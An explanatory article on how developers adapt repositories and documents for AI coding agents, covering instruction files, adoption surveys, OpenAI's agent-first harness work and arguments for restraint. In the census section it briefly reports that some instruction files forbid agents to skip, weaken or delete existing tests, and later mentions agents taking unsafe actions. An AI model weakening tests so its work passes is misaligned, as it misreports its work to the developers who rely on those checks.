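# Adapting codebases and documents to AI assistants

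## What people change for AI assistants, and how common it is

Programmers and organisations that use AI assistants have started to adapt their code and documents to them. They write instruction files for the assistant, rearrange and rename code so that it finds things sooner, and publish manuals in formats that software can read easily. An adaptation here means any change to code, documents or working practice intended to make an AI assistant perform better.

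Most of the practice has developed around coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in repeated steps to complete a task. Earlier assistants mostly suggested the next few lines to a person who was typing. Anthropic released its agent Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with the Codex command-line tool in April. By October 2026, about a quarter of popular, active open-source projects kept a file of instructions for such agents. People still disagree about whether the effort is worthwhile and how it affects those who share the adapted code.

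### How an agent reads a repository

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) notes that new human contributors learn a project's habits largely through review, where colleagues tell them which commands to run and when a change counts as done. An agent often starts work without that guidance. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. A decision the team made about the database last month won't affect the agent's work unless someone wrote it down where the agent will read it, or the agent saved a note in an earlier session.

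The harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions, also fills the model's context window. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's harness does this. Before the developer's request, it adds the model's general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the model may write to, any directions the developer has supplied and the name of the current directory. The model then either writes a message to the developer, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as running a shell command. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the existing text and sends it all back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn. Each file the agent opens therefore stays in the window until the accumulated text passes a threshold and the harness replaces that text with a shorter version.

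Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a small bug fix, with token counts that Anthropic describes as representative. A developer asks Claude Code to fix an error that users of a web application get after the application renews their login credential. Before the developer types the 45-token request, the context window already holds about 7,850 tokens. Anthropic's own instructions make up 4,200 of these and the project's instruction file 1,800. The rest is mostly notes from earlier sessions, the developer's personal preferences and short descriptions of available tools.

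The agent opens the main login file (2,400 tokens), follows a reference to the module that manages credentials (1,100), then reads the code that connects the two to the rest of the application (1,800) and the existing tests (1,600). The project has one set of rules for its API directory and another for its test files, and the harness loads each set when the agent first opens a matching file, as it does for two of these files. A text search across the code adds 600 tokens. The agent then explains that the application cancels the old credential too early. It edits the login file, adds a test that would catch the same fault again, runs the test suite and writes a summary. The developer sees the edits in full but only a pass count from the tests, although the test output takes up 1,200 tokens of the context window. The developer can then have the agent commit the change and push it to the shared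 repository as a pull request, a proposed change that needs someone's approval before it joins the main code.

In total, the fix takes a little under 20,000 tokens, about a third of them for the four files. That is about a tenth of the 200,000-token window in the walkthrough and a fiftieth of the 1-million-token window that Anthropic offers on its current models, so a small repair comes nowhere near filling either. Saving tokens is still useful because old text uses tokens again with every message, and Anthropic warns that Claude follows long instruction files less reliably.

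### An instruction file, line by line

An instruction file is a text file in a repository that tells coding agents how to work there. The two most common names are CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session, and AGENTS.md. The companies behind several coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor, Amp and Factory, developed AGENTS.md together as an open format in 2025. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now maintains it. The format's website describes it as a "README for agents". A README introduces a project to human visitors, and the format's makers wanted a separate place for build steps and conventions that would clutter it. The format has no required fields. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in repositories without a CLAUDE.md, as part of a wider move toward a single file name.

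Here is a short invented example, for a company that sells ferry tickets:

```
# AGENTS.md

Ferry ticket service. API code in src/api/, tests in tests/.

- Install dependencies with `pnpm install`.
- Run one test file with `pnpm test tests/<name>.test.ts`.
- Before finishing, run `pnpm lint` and `pnpm test`. Both must pass.
- Store prices as whole cents, never as decimals.
- Do not edit src/generated/. Edit schema.yaml and run `pnpm generate`.
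- Pull request titles: [area] short description
```

The opening description saves the agent a round of listing directories. JavaScript and TypeScript projects use several rival package managers, so the install command shows which one to use. Running one test file at a time is faster and produces less output than running them all. The line about `pnpm lint` and `pnpm test` defines "finished" (a linter checks code for errors and style problems). The rule on prices records a decision that an agent might not infer from the few files it opens. The rule on `src/generated/` is needed because a program writes those files and will overwrite the agent's edits the next time it runs. The title format is for the people who review the result.

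Anthropic advises developers to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, when a reviewer catches something Claude should have known about the codebase, or when a new teammate would need the same explanation. It recommends keeping the file under 200 lines and making each line concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

An agent can ignore the instructions in such a file. Anthropic says Claude treats it as "context, not enforced configuration". If the ferry company must prevent every edit to `src/generated/`, it needs an enforced check, such as a test, linter or permission setting that automatically blocks those edits.

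### The other kinds of adaptation

Instruction files are the easiest adaptation to count, which is probably why researchers have studied them most. Some contain very specific instructions. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a file from the Marvin project, whose developers want the agent to search with the program `rg` rather than the older `grep`.

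Longer procedures can go into a skill file. The harness shows the model a one-line description of each skill and loads the full text only when a task needs it. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of a developer who checks every user interface change by hand. Once the developer writes those checks into a file called SKILL.md, the agent can do more of them itself.

Teams with large projects may also adapt the repository's layout. The AGENTS.md format allows a separate file in each subproject, and agents follow the one nearest to the code they are editing. The format's website reported that OpenAI's main repository had 88 of these files. Naming also matters because agents find code by searching for text. In the login fix, the agent searched for `refreshToken`, which would miss a module that calls the same thing `renewalKey`. Making the names consistent is an adaptation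 for agents, but most style guides recommend it anyway.

Developers can also write commands and error messages for the agent. In Anthropic's walkthrough, a formatting program runs after each edit and reports back through a special field that the harness passes to the model, while its ordinary printed output goes to a log. Anthropic advises keeping these reports short because they enter the context window in full. A developer might likewise rewrite a script's terse "config error" to name the missing setting and the command that adds it.

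The influence of AI assistants on the choice of programming language is harder to document. A team starting a new service might pick TypeScript over a rarer language because its agent makes fewer mistakes in TypeScript, but that decision leaves no file for researchers to find. Documentation written for machines is easier to find. For example, the plain-text copy of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* opens with a pointer to llms.txt, an index of the whole manual for software to fetch first.

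### A census of instruction files

The best count of instruction files comes from Zarzycki, who surveyed public GitHub repositories on 16 October 2026. He included repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, the usual rough measure of popularity), some activity in the preceding 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages, but excluded archived projects and copies of other projects. GitHub's search returned 22,854 repositories, and Zarzycki checked the root (top-level) directory of each for a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Unlike most earlier work, his survey included repositories whether or not anyone had used an agent there.

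At least one of the two files appeared in 6,006 of these repositories, or 26.3%. The share rises with popularity, from 23.2% of projects with 1,000 to 5,000 stars to 59.6% of those with more than 100,000, although the top group has only 89 repositories. Adding the formats of other tools, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, raises the overall figure to 29.1%. The figure varies by language, from 40.8% for TypeScript to 13.0% for C, but this isn't evidence that anyone chose TypeScript to suit an agent. Projects about language models, generative AI or agents make up 27.9% of the repositories with instruction files, compared with 13.3% of comparable repositories without them, so part of the adoption comes from people who build these tools.

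Zarzycki treated a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one "instruction set", so that a project where one file just points to the other isn't counted twice. The median set has 818 words. A tenth have fewer than about 160 words and a tenth have more than 3,000, so both the ferry company's few lines and a fair-sized handbook are within the normal range.

To find out what the sets contain, Zarzycki used Claude Haiku 5.5 to split them into 341,852 statements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then classified the statements in a sample of 1,198 files, and the main percentages come from that sample. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and 17.6% are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. The table shows the share of repositories with at least one rule on each of the most common subjects.

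| Subject of the rule | Repositories with such a rule |
|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% |
| Building, environment and delivery | 72.6% |
| How the agent should work and behave | 67.3% |
| Documentation | 61.7% |
| Testing | 60.2% |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% |

Repositories agree on broad subjects, but their specific rules vary considerably. The most common specific subject, checking the work before declaring it done, has a rule in only 49.7% of repositories. Some rules seem to be responses to bad experience. For example, 4.9% of files with rules on writing tests forbid the agent to skip, weaken or delete existing tests. Other rules cover etiquette, such as whether a commit message should credit the AI.

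Machines wrote some of this text. Claude Code and Codex each have a command, `/init`, that drafts an instruction file from the code, and 15.8% of the sets match a signature associated with such a command. Zarzycki also looked for blocks that programming tools insert automatically, paragraphs that appear word for word in other owners' projects, and files whose first commit carries an AI marker. Of the sets with a usable history, 33.1% show at least one of these four signs. That is a poor estimate of how much a machine wrote. It could be too high, because a person may have written a shared paragraph and an AI-marked commit doesn't show who wrote which line. It could also be too low, because many tools leave no signature. In addition, 81.8% of the sets were edited after creation, so most files have changed since their first draft.

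There is only weak evidence that the models classify statements accurately, so the subject percentages may not be reliable. Zarzycki, the only human reviewer, classified 60 of the 100 statements he had drawn before looking at the models' answers, stopping early because the work took longer than planned. Leaving references aside, he and the models agreed on whether a statement was a description or a rule in 82 to 83% of cases, but they agreed on the broad subject area in only 43 to 50%. The larger models, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, agreed with each other far more, scoring 0.76 to 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewer and the models scored only 0.33 to 0.40 when sorting statements into descriptions, references and rules. Part of the difficulty is that one statement can fit several categories. For example, "Install dependencies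 with `pnpm install`" describes the project, points to a command and gives an order.

This problem does not affect the adoption figures, since finding a file by its name takes no judgement. It does not affect the word counts or the verbatim signatures either. The subject percentages are best treated as the models' interpretation of the files. With one reviewer and 60 statements, it is also unclear whether a second person would have agreed with Zarzycki or with the models.

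For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from repositories where coding agents had already contributed. Two people independently sorted 332 of the files into sixteen types of content. They agreed on 80.3% of their labels, and a third person helped settle the rest. Testing was the most common type, appearing in 75.9% of files, followed by implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%). Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. Zarzycki later used a model to sort the census files into the same sixteen types and, after correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many, estimated that 28% covered security, with an interval of 22 to 33%. The two samples differ in date and kind of project, so the higher figure may or may not mean that developers have become more careful. In both studies, most files don't mention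 security.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also tracked the files over time and found that they mostly grow. A typical edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every format. In a hand-checked sample of 100 edits, 66 added directions, and the checkers recorded only 19 deletions.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other researchers have published adoption figures from 5% to over 60%. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) looked at mature projects late in 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched a much broader set for any file that pointed to a coding agent. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026) and *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026)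 both started from AIDev, a collection of repositories that have received pull requests from coding agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also started from AIDev.

| Study | Repositories | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 10,000 mature projects begun before 2024 | any of four file formats | 5% |
| Robbes and colleagues | 128,018 projects | any visible file linked to a coding agent | 10% |
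| Díaz and colleagues | agent-using projects of every size | any of seven practices | 21.7% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 8,370 agent-using projects with 5 or more stars | any of three file formats | 23% |
| Zarzycki | 22,854 popular, active projects | AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the root | 26.3% |
| Shanto and colleagues | 1,000 agent-using projects, split by popularity | any of four file formats | 50.2% and 66.2% |

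Timing explains most of the gap between 5% and 26.3%. Zarzycki dated the first surviving instruction file in each repository, and 78% of those dates fall in 2026. By the end of 2025, only about 1,300 of the census repositories (5.7%) had one, which is close to the 5% that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found at that time. The comparison is slightly inexact because the census leaves out files that projects have since deleted.

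Popularity matters nearly as much. Díaz and colleagues weighted their sample to represent all 116,211 repositories in AIDev, including the many personal projects with no stars, and estimated that 21.7% had instruction files. Among repositories with more than 100 stars, the figure was 65.3%. Shanto and colleagues sampled mostly well-known projects, so their numbers are high. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, a study of how people review instruction files, cites an even higher figure from Galster and colleagues, who found that 90.6% of repositories configured for agent tools have such files. Every repository in that group had already set something up for an agent, so the figure shows which kind of setup is most common but gives little indication of how many projects have instruction files.

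Counting files also understates agent use. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22 to 29% of their projects used coding agents, more than twice the share with a visible file. In nearly half of the projects behind the lower estimate, the only sign of an agent was in the commit history. Another 2,606 projects had no visible agent file but had told their version control system to ignore such files, which suggests that some developers keep their instructions private. A quarter is therefore a sound figure for popular, active open-source projects in October 2026. The share is surely lower for GitHub as a whole, and none of these studies covers companies' private code.

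Suppliers also adapt their models to existing code and tools. They train the models on public code, so the models learn the practices of widely used projects, and they train them to work with the suppliers' own tools. Bolin mentions that Codex comes with separate instructions for particular models. Training always lags behind current software, so some makers of programming tools now add text to other people's instruction files to make up for it. Zarzycki found 44 projects in which the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, had inserted a warning to the model that the framework may no longer match the model's training data.

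## The case for writing for the assistant first

Most of the adaptations described so far add something for agents to a project still organized for people. Some programmers want to go further and argue that if agents do most of the reading and writing, the layout, documents, tools and perhaps even the programming language should suit the agent. People would decide what to build, improve the agent's working environment and set the checks its work must pass.

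*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), the fullest account of a team working this way, describes how a small group at OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo uses "harness" broadly to mean everything the team built around the agent, including documents and linters.

### A product with no hand-written code

The team made its first commit to an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex, running GPT-5, generated the first folders, build settings and application framework from a few existing templates, and wrote the first AGENTS.md. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code. Three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

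Nobody built the same product by hand, so that estimate has no comparison behind it. The line count is also a poor guide, because it includes documentation and internal tools, and Codex sometimes rewrote functions that a team would normally import from a public library. But the numbers show why the engineers stopped reading everything. A million lines over 1,500 changes is nearly 670 lines per change. At the reported rate of 3.5 changes per engineer per day, each engineer would have had more than 2,300 lines to read daily.

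In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. He blames this more on Codex's surroundings than on the model, because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed to reach a large goal. When Codex failed at a feature, the engineers split the feature into smaller pieces and had Codex build those first. They also asked what was missing from the repository and had Codex add it.

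### What the team built around the agent

The engineers first tried putting all their guidance into one large AGENTS.md. The file used up space in the context window that the task and the code needed, and it marked so many rules as important that Codex couldn't prioritize them. The rules also went out of date, and a program could not easily check one long document for stale or missing parts.

They replaced it with a table of contents, a file of about 100 lines. It points to a `docs/` folder with design documents, product specifications, notes on security and reliability, and a file that grades the quality of each part of the product. An agent working on sign-up can follow the pointer to the specification for new users without opening the rest.

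Plans are in the repository too. A small change gets a brief, temporary plan, while complex work gets a file that records progress and decisions. Finished plans stay next to the active ones, so a later agent can see why an earlier agent chose a design.

Each business area has the same layers, from type definitions through configuration and data storage to the user interface, and the layers may depend on each other in one direction only. Codex wrote the linters and structural tests that block any change that breaks this structure. Other enforced checks cover naming, file size and the format of log messages. When a check fails, its error message includes repair instructions, which go straight into the agent's context window.

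Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, explains in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) why a team needs both documents and checks. Documents steer the agent before it acts, but without checks nobody learns whether the documents worked. With checks alone, the agent keeps making and correcting the same mistakes.

The team also gave Codex access to the running application. Codex can start a separate copy for each change, operate it through Chrome's developer tools, take screenshots and search the logs, so an engineer can ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds and Codex can check whether it has succeeded. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

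This did not keep the code tidy. Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including the bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday clearing up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using shared utilities instead of many private helpers. Scheduled agents now look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Another agent looks for documents that no longer match the code.

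### Human review and human taste

Team members can review a pull request, but they don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they approve it. By the time of the interview, most human review happened after the change was merged. Lopopolo compared his position to leading an organisation of 500 people, where he would read a sample of the code to see which teams were struggling.

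At first, the agent that wrote the code gave in to every comment from reviewing agents, and some changes never settled. The engineers then told the reviewing agents to lean toward merging and allowed the writing agent to refuse or postpone comments. That let changes move forward, but it also means the reviewer starts out inclined to approve.

The team lets very few problems hold up a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the agents often deal with it in a later run. Lopopolo writes that this would be irresponsible in a team that produces little code, but that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

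Lopopolo accepts code that a human programmer might find ugly, as long as it is correct, maintainable and readable for later agents. Human taste still shapes the code through the written rules that agents follow. When a missing timeout caused an alert, for example, he could ask Codex to add the timeout and update the reliability document to require one on every network call. If agents don't follow a written rule reliably, the team turns it into an enforced check.

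Taste also affects the choice of technology. Lopopolo prefers tools that people call "boring", because they combine easily, change slowly and appear often in the models' training data. But OpenAI has sometimes put the needs of the product ahead of the model's strengths. Its engineers wrote the Codex command-line tool in Rust when models handled Python and TypeScript much better. The head of Codex, Tibo Sottiaux, said on a podcast that the core of an agent had to be robust, secure and efficient, as 龙玥 reports in *Codex主管Tibo*.

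In *Harness Engineering*, a first response to Lopopolo on Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler (2026) observes that all the measures he describes protect the internal quality of the code. The one large gap she finds is the lack of any verification that the product does what its users need. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

Böckeler's first point is a little too strong, because Lopopolo describes Codex reproducing a bug, recording a video of the failure, fixing it and recording a second video. In the interview he added that a person must approve a basic test of the application before each release. But if the same agent interprets the request, writes the fix and films the result, it can carry an initial misunderstanding through every step. To answer her, Lopopolo would need to report how many faults reached users, and he doesn't. In her later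 article, Böckeler writes that most people who give agents a lot of freedom rely on AI-written tests and some manual testing. She considers the AI-written tests "not good enough yet".

### Layouts and languages for agents

OpenAI's team could choose its layout from the first day, whereas Houston (2025), in *Stop Writing Code for Humans*, reached the idea while working on existing code. He was using his coding agent, mycoder, to improve mycoder itself, and noticed that it struggled in places that people considered "well-organized". It had trouble with deep folders, many small packages, and re-exports, where one file passes on code that another file defines.

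Suppose the ferry company's `FareTable` component is defined in one file, and a chain of three index files re-exports it so that other code can import it from a short path. A programmer whose editor jumps straight to the definition will hardly notice the chain, but an agent may have to open each file in turn to find the component.

Houston recommends importing from the original file, keeping folders shallow and using few packages; one of his examples reduces seventeen to three. He also replaced some naming conventions, where mistakes show up only when the program runs, with declarations that the TypeScript compiler can check. He reports that mycoder's success rate on the affected tasks then rose from about 60% to nearly 100%. He doesn't name the model or say how many tasks he counted, so this is a developer's impression of one project in early 2025.

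His advice is less radical than his title. He thinks the same changes help people, especially newcomers, and he calls keeping separate documentation for AI a mistake. When an agent looks for a file in the wrong place, he takes it as a hint that a new colleague would look there too.

OpenAI's repository has about 500 packages for a team of seven, which contradicts one of Houston's recommendations. Lopopolo explains that each engineer directs agents that do the work of 10 to 50 people, and strict boundaries keep the agents from interfering with each other. He also wants packages to share the same internal structure, so that an agent familiar with one package can navigate another. Houston was running an older agent on a much smaller project. Both men recommend consistency, but their accounts don't establish how many packages a project should have in general.

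*A Language For Agents* (Ronacher, 2026) applies similar reasoning to programming languages. Because typing out code is laborious, many languages let programmers omit details such as a value's type, which the editor can work out. Agents make typing out code much less laborious, but they often read files as plain text, without the information an editor would show. People reading pull requests have the same problem. Ronacher would accept longer code if it were less ambiguous.

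In his experience, agents do best when they can understand a piece of code from the few files they have open and can find the rest with a simple text search. He praises Go because a function from another package almost always appears with the package's name in front of it. Go also forbids circular dependencies between packages and caches test results, so an agent can quickly find out what a change has affected. He finds that agents struggle with macros, which generate code that doesn't appear in the file, and with aliases, which give one thing several names.

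Ronacher agrees with Lopopolo that models work better in languages that are common in their training data, and he now uses TypeScript where he would once have used Python. But he thinks tools and stability matter as well. Swift is also common, yet the tools for building Apple applications are so awkward that agents have trouble with them. Zig is rarer and changes quickly, but agents can still manage it with the right documentation. He concludes that a new language could succeed if it had familiar syntax and good tools.

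Ronacher suggests judging languages by how many edits and attempts an agent needs for common tasks. That would be better than arguing from taste, but his essay contains no such counts. The results would also depend on the model. One of his complaints about Lisp is that models lose track of closing parentheses, and he expects that later models may stop doing this.

### Testing the argument

The case for putting the assistant first rests on four premises:

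1. Agents are the main readers of the project.
2. What an agent cannot reach does not exist for it.
3. An agent's failure often shows a defect in its surroundings.
4. A repair to the surroundings pays off on every later task.

If all four hold, an hour spent improving the repository is worth more than an hour spent correcting one piece of code.

Agents are the main readers of OpenAI's repository because the team made that a rule. Elsewhere it varies, and Robbes and colleagues estimated that fewer than a third of the projects they studied used coding agents. People also still need to understand code that they no longer write. Lopopolo said he had "lost track very often" of the state of the code, and his team meets for 45 minutes every day to share what its members know. Ronacher thinks that understanding code becomes more important as agents produce more of it. Agents may open files more often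 than people do, but it doesn't follow that human readers can come second, since people still have to answer for the product.

Lopopolo applies the idea even to debugging tools. Some early users had performance problems and sent in a recording of the application's activity. An engineer spent an afternoon with Codex building a tool to display the recording. Lopopolo later decided the effort was wasted, because Codex could have read the file and found the fault in five minutes. He is probably right about the time, but the display would have helped the engineer notice if Codex had named the wrong cause.

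Agents cannot see decisions that nobody wrote down, which is a good reason to write them down. They can reach more of the written ones as they get more tools. In February 2026, Lopopolo listed chat threads and Google Docs among the things Codex could not see. By April, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, described colleagues at OpenAI asking agents to study the code, Slack or Notion before drafting a plan. The reason to keep written decisions in the repository is that they can then change together with the code, and a linter can check them.

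Symphony is a program that gives every open task on a team's planning board to an agent. The engineer who built it first tried it on a plain to-do application that had not been prepared for agents, and recalls in *Building Symphony* that the result was "total chaos". Agents working in parallel broke each other's code and struggled to get a working copy of the application running. The same program was useful on the team's own repository, which had been prepared for agents. This is the clearest example of a codebase's preparation affecting how well agents work, although the to-do project also had an agent endlessly inventing new feature requests, which would strain any team.

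Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, examined 246 repositories and 57 publications and found almost nothing that anyone had properly measured. The exception was a test in which one model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses (the software that runs the model). Its success rate ranged from 68% to 88%, a difference of five tasks. Because the test compared harnesses, it doesn't show that rearranging a repository would help as much.

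Other failures come from the model. Böckeler lists misdiagnosed bugs, unnecessary features and misunderstood instructions, and says that neither ordinary checks nor AI reviewers catch these reliably. Lopopolo reports that his engineers each merged about 3.5 pull requests a day at the end of December. In January they switched to GPT-5.2, did no other work on the repository, and reached between five and ten. The better model had removed some of the obstacles, so a team that blames its repository for every failure will write some rules that the next model doesn't need.

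Lopopolo estimates that the first six weeks went at a tenth of the pace of work by hand, and the whole five months at ten times that pace. If so, the benefits came late, with the remaining sixteen weeks going at nearly fourteen times the pace of work by hand. Both estimates are rough, but a short project might never have made up the time it lost at the start.

Some repairs also become outdated when the models change. When the team moved to GPT-5.3, Codex gained the ability to run commands in the background and became less likely to wait for slow builds. The engineers spent a week trying several build systems until a build took less than a minute. Early versions of Symphony allowed Codex only to write code and left the other steps to a fixed program. Kotliarskyi and colleagues dropped that restriction once the models could handle more of the process. Lopopolo's answer is to prefer repairs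 that are good engineering with any model, such as tests. A rule about timeouts would meet that standard. Redesigning a build system because one model is less likely to wait is harder to justify that way, even if people like fast builds too.

OpenAI's later reports describe higher output and some new problems. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose sixfold on some teams in the first three weeks with Symphony. But they chose which teams to mention, and the number of merged changes is a poor measure of their value. Engineers lost the chance to correct an agent halfway through a task, and agents sometimes produced something that missed the goal entirely. The teams responded by adding documentation, tools and checks, and they still direct Codex themselves when the work is ambiguous.

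In November 2026, OpenAI's Brian Yang told a conference that engineers had built the advertising product in ChatGPT in six weeks, again without human-written code. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), they used several layers of tests and isolated environments, and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang still listed poor code and unsafe actions by agents among the problems, and he advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

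Almost all of this experience comes from new projects at a company that sells the agent. Lopopolo warned that his team began with an empty repository and that others should not assume the method applies generally. He had heard from readers who gave his article to a coding agent and asked it to rearrange their repositories, and he called the results "wildly effective" but offered no measurements. Böckeler doubts that the effort would be worthwhile for many older applications. She compares it to running an automatic code checker on a codebase that has never had one, where the team is overwhelmed by warnings. Old code with unclear boundaries would benefit most from better checks but is also the hardest to build them for.

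## The case for restraint

Developers who leave their repositories as they are often give three reasons together: that clear code already suits an agent, that the next model will manage without help, and that the people responsible for a codebase will lose control of it if it is arranged for machines. Any of these could be true without the others, and they lead to different advice. Someone who thinks clear code is enough should make it clearer, someone who trusts the next model should wait for it, and someone who fears losing control may turn down an adaptation even though it works.

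### Clear code already serves both readers

Neither a person nor a model can take in a large program at once. Programmers use good names, small functions and separate modules because these reduce how much a reader has to keep in mind. If models struggle for the same reason, the same habits should help them, and a separate set of rules for models would add work for little benefit.

In *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too*, Dave Thomas, a co-author of the programming handbook *The Pragmatic Programmer*, says he reached this view while trying to do the opposite. He was writing a skill file about good code in the language Elixir when he asked himself why he was making the code readable for himself if an AI would do most of the work on it. So he asked Claude which style rules would suit it.

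Claude designed a series of experiments. It wrote the same code in two or more styles and gave each version to a separate agent with the same task. Thomas and Claude both graded the results, and their scores were usually close. After two days, Claude summed up its findings in six rules:

- Use long, descriptive names.
- Have no more than five local variables in one place, counting parameters.
- Keep functions very small, at around four lines.
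- Keep modules under about 700 lines, each with a single job.
- Remove dependencies between parts of the program.
- Write good comments.

Thomas had expected something like minified JavaScript, the compressed code that websites send to browsers, but he got advice that a teacher might give in the first week of a programming course.

The agreement may be less meaningful than Thomas suggests. He values it because Claude found the rules by experiment and not by reading books like his, but Claude's training data almost certainly includes decades of this advice. Claude also chose the styles to compare, graded the results and wrote the summary. Thomas's own grades are some protection, but he knew the traditional advice too. He doesn't name the Claude model, say how many trials it ran or give figures for how much each rule helped. The exact limits are especially doubtful. One reader commented that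 real code always contains a few very large pieces, and that the alternative may be worse.

The rule about comments complicates his conclusion. Thomas, an expert on writing for people, had argued for decades that code should do without comments, and the experiment changed his advice. Claude recommended a short description at the top of each module, so that an agent could decide whether to read the rest, and notes on anything unusual. People may have wanted such comments all along; another reader wrote that he almost always found Claude's comments useful.

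Thomas suspects that people and models share a limit on attention, though he says he hasn't tested this. Mark Seemann makes a similar suggestion in *AI-friendly code?* (2026). His book *Code That Fits in Your Head* is based on the idea that human short-term memory is very small. In it, he recommends building a program from a few parts, each made of a few smaller parts, and so on. Seemann had read complaints that models break more things as a system grows, and he wonders whether his methods would help models too. He doesn't claim that they would, and he warns that a brain is not a computer.

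Human short-term memory and a model's context window differ greatly in size. Thomas puts short-term memory at six to eight items, while a million-token window holds roughly 100,000 lines of code at ten tokens a line. The comparison works better if the problem is using information rather than storing it. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. That would make small, separate parts useful to an agent even when the whole program fits in the window.

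In practice, restraint means taking more care with code. Thoughtworks' *AI-friendly code design* (2025) warns that some developers are reluctant to review large AI-made changes and justify this by saying an AI will handle later modifications anyway. Thoughtworks responds that assistants also do better with well-organised code. The programmer Sean Goedecke has a similar view of prose. He encourages people to write more and to keep their work outside paywalls so that models can read it, but he wouldn't change his style for them because he sees little reason to think an "AI-friendly" style works.

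People who favour adaptation have two replies. In *AI Can't Read Your Docs*, an engineer who blogs as sshh calls it a trap to expect agents to learn "our messy, human-centric systems". He considers documentation necessary but insufficient, and would redesign software and libraries with the agent as their main user. Adam Tornhill, who writes about software design, makes the more modest claim, based on his own research, that agents need better code than people do. If so, the same qualities in code help both, but code that satisfies experienced staff may still be too messy for an agent. An agent in a new session lacks a long-serving programmer's knowledge of which misleading function names to ignore.

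Even with excellent code, an agent can also lack information that colleagues share in review, such as which tests must pass before a change counts as finished.

### The next model will make the work pointless

Some adaptations only make up for a weakness in the model, so a better model makes them unnecessary, as happened with the restrictions in early versions of Symphony. People who build coding agents know this problem well because they have to revise their harnesses for each new model.

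According to Rajasekaran, each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that assumption may be wrong from the start or go out of date. Anthropic repeats the warning in *Agent Harness Design* (2026) and in *Scaling Managed Agents*. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that a workaround for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become "dead weight" by Opus 4.5.

The largest example comes from Claude Code. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the team removed over 80% of the system prompt (the general instructions the harness gives the model) for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

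The old system prompt included an instruction to write no comments by default, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. This could conflict with a request for documentation from a user or a skill file, and Claude then had to work out which instruction to follow. Under the new prompt, Claude is instead instructed to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. This makes existing code more important as a guide, which benefits anyone who has kept theirs clear.

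These results support waiting only up to a point. The cut applied to instructions that Anthropic writes for every user, so it doesn't show that a project could delete 80% of its own instruction file. It also applied only to the newest models, and in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu explains that older models still get the full prompt. Willison, a programmer who interviewed Wu on stage, pointed out that this is difficult for anyone who gives simpler tasks to cheaper models. Waiting for a better model doesn't help with those tasks if a team keeps using the cheaper ones for them.

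Rajasekaran's own experiments also show that some support remains useful. He asked for a program for making retro video games and compared a single agent with a group of three, all running Opus 4.5. In the group, one agent expanded the request into a specification, one wrote the code, and one tested the running application. The single agent produced a game that did not respond to the player, while the group produced a playable one but cost more than twenty times as much.

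He then tried to simplify the arrangement drastically but couldn't match the original results, so he began removing one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, he stopped dividing the work into short stages. He kept the planning agent because the coding agent built a less complete application without it. The testing agent was unnecessary for tasks that the model did reliably alone, but it still caught problems in harder ones. People tend to give better models harder tasks, so this kind of help may remain necessary, though for different work.

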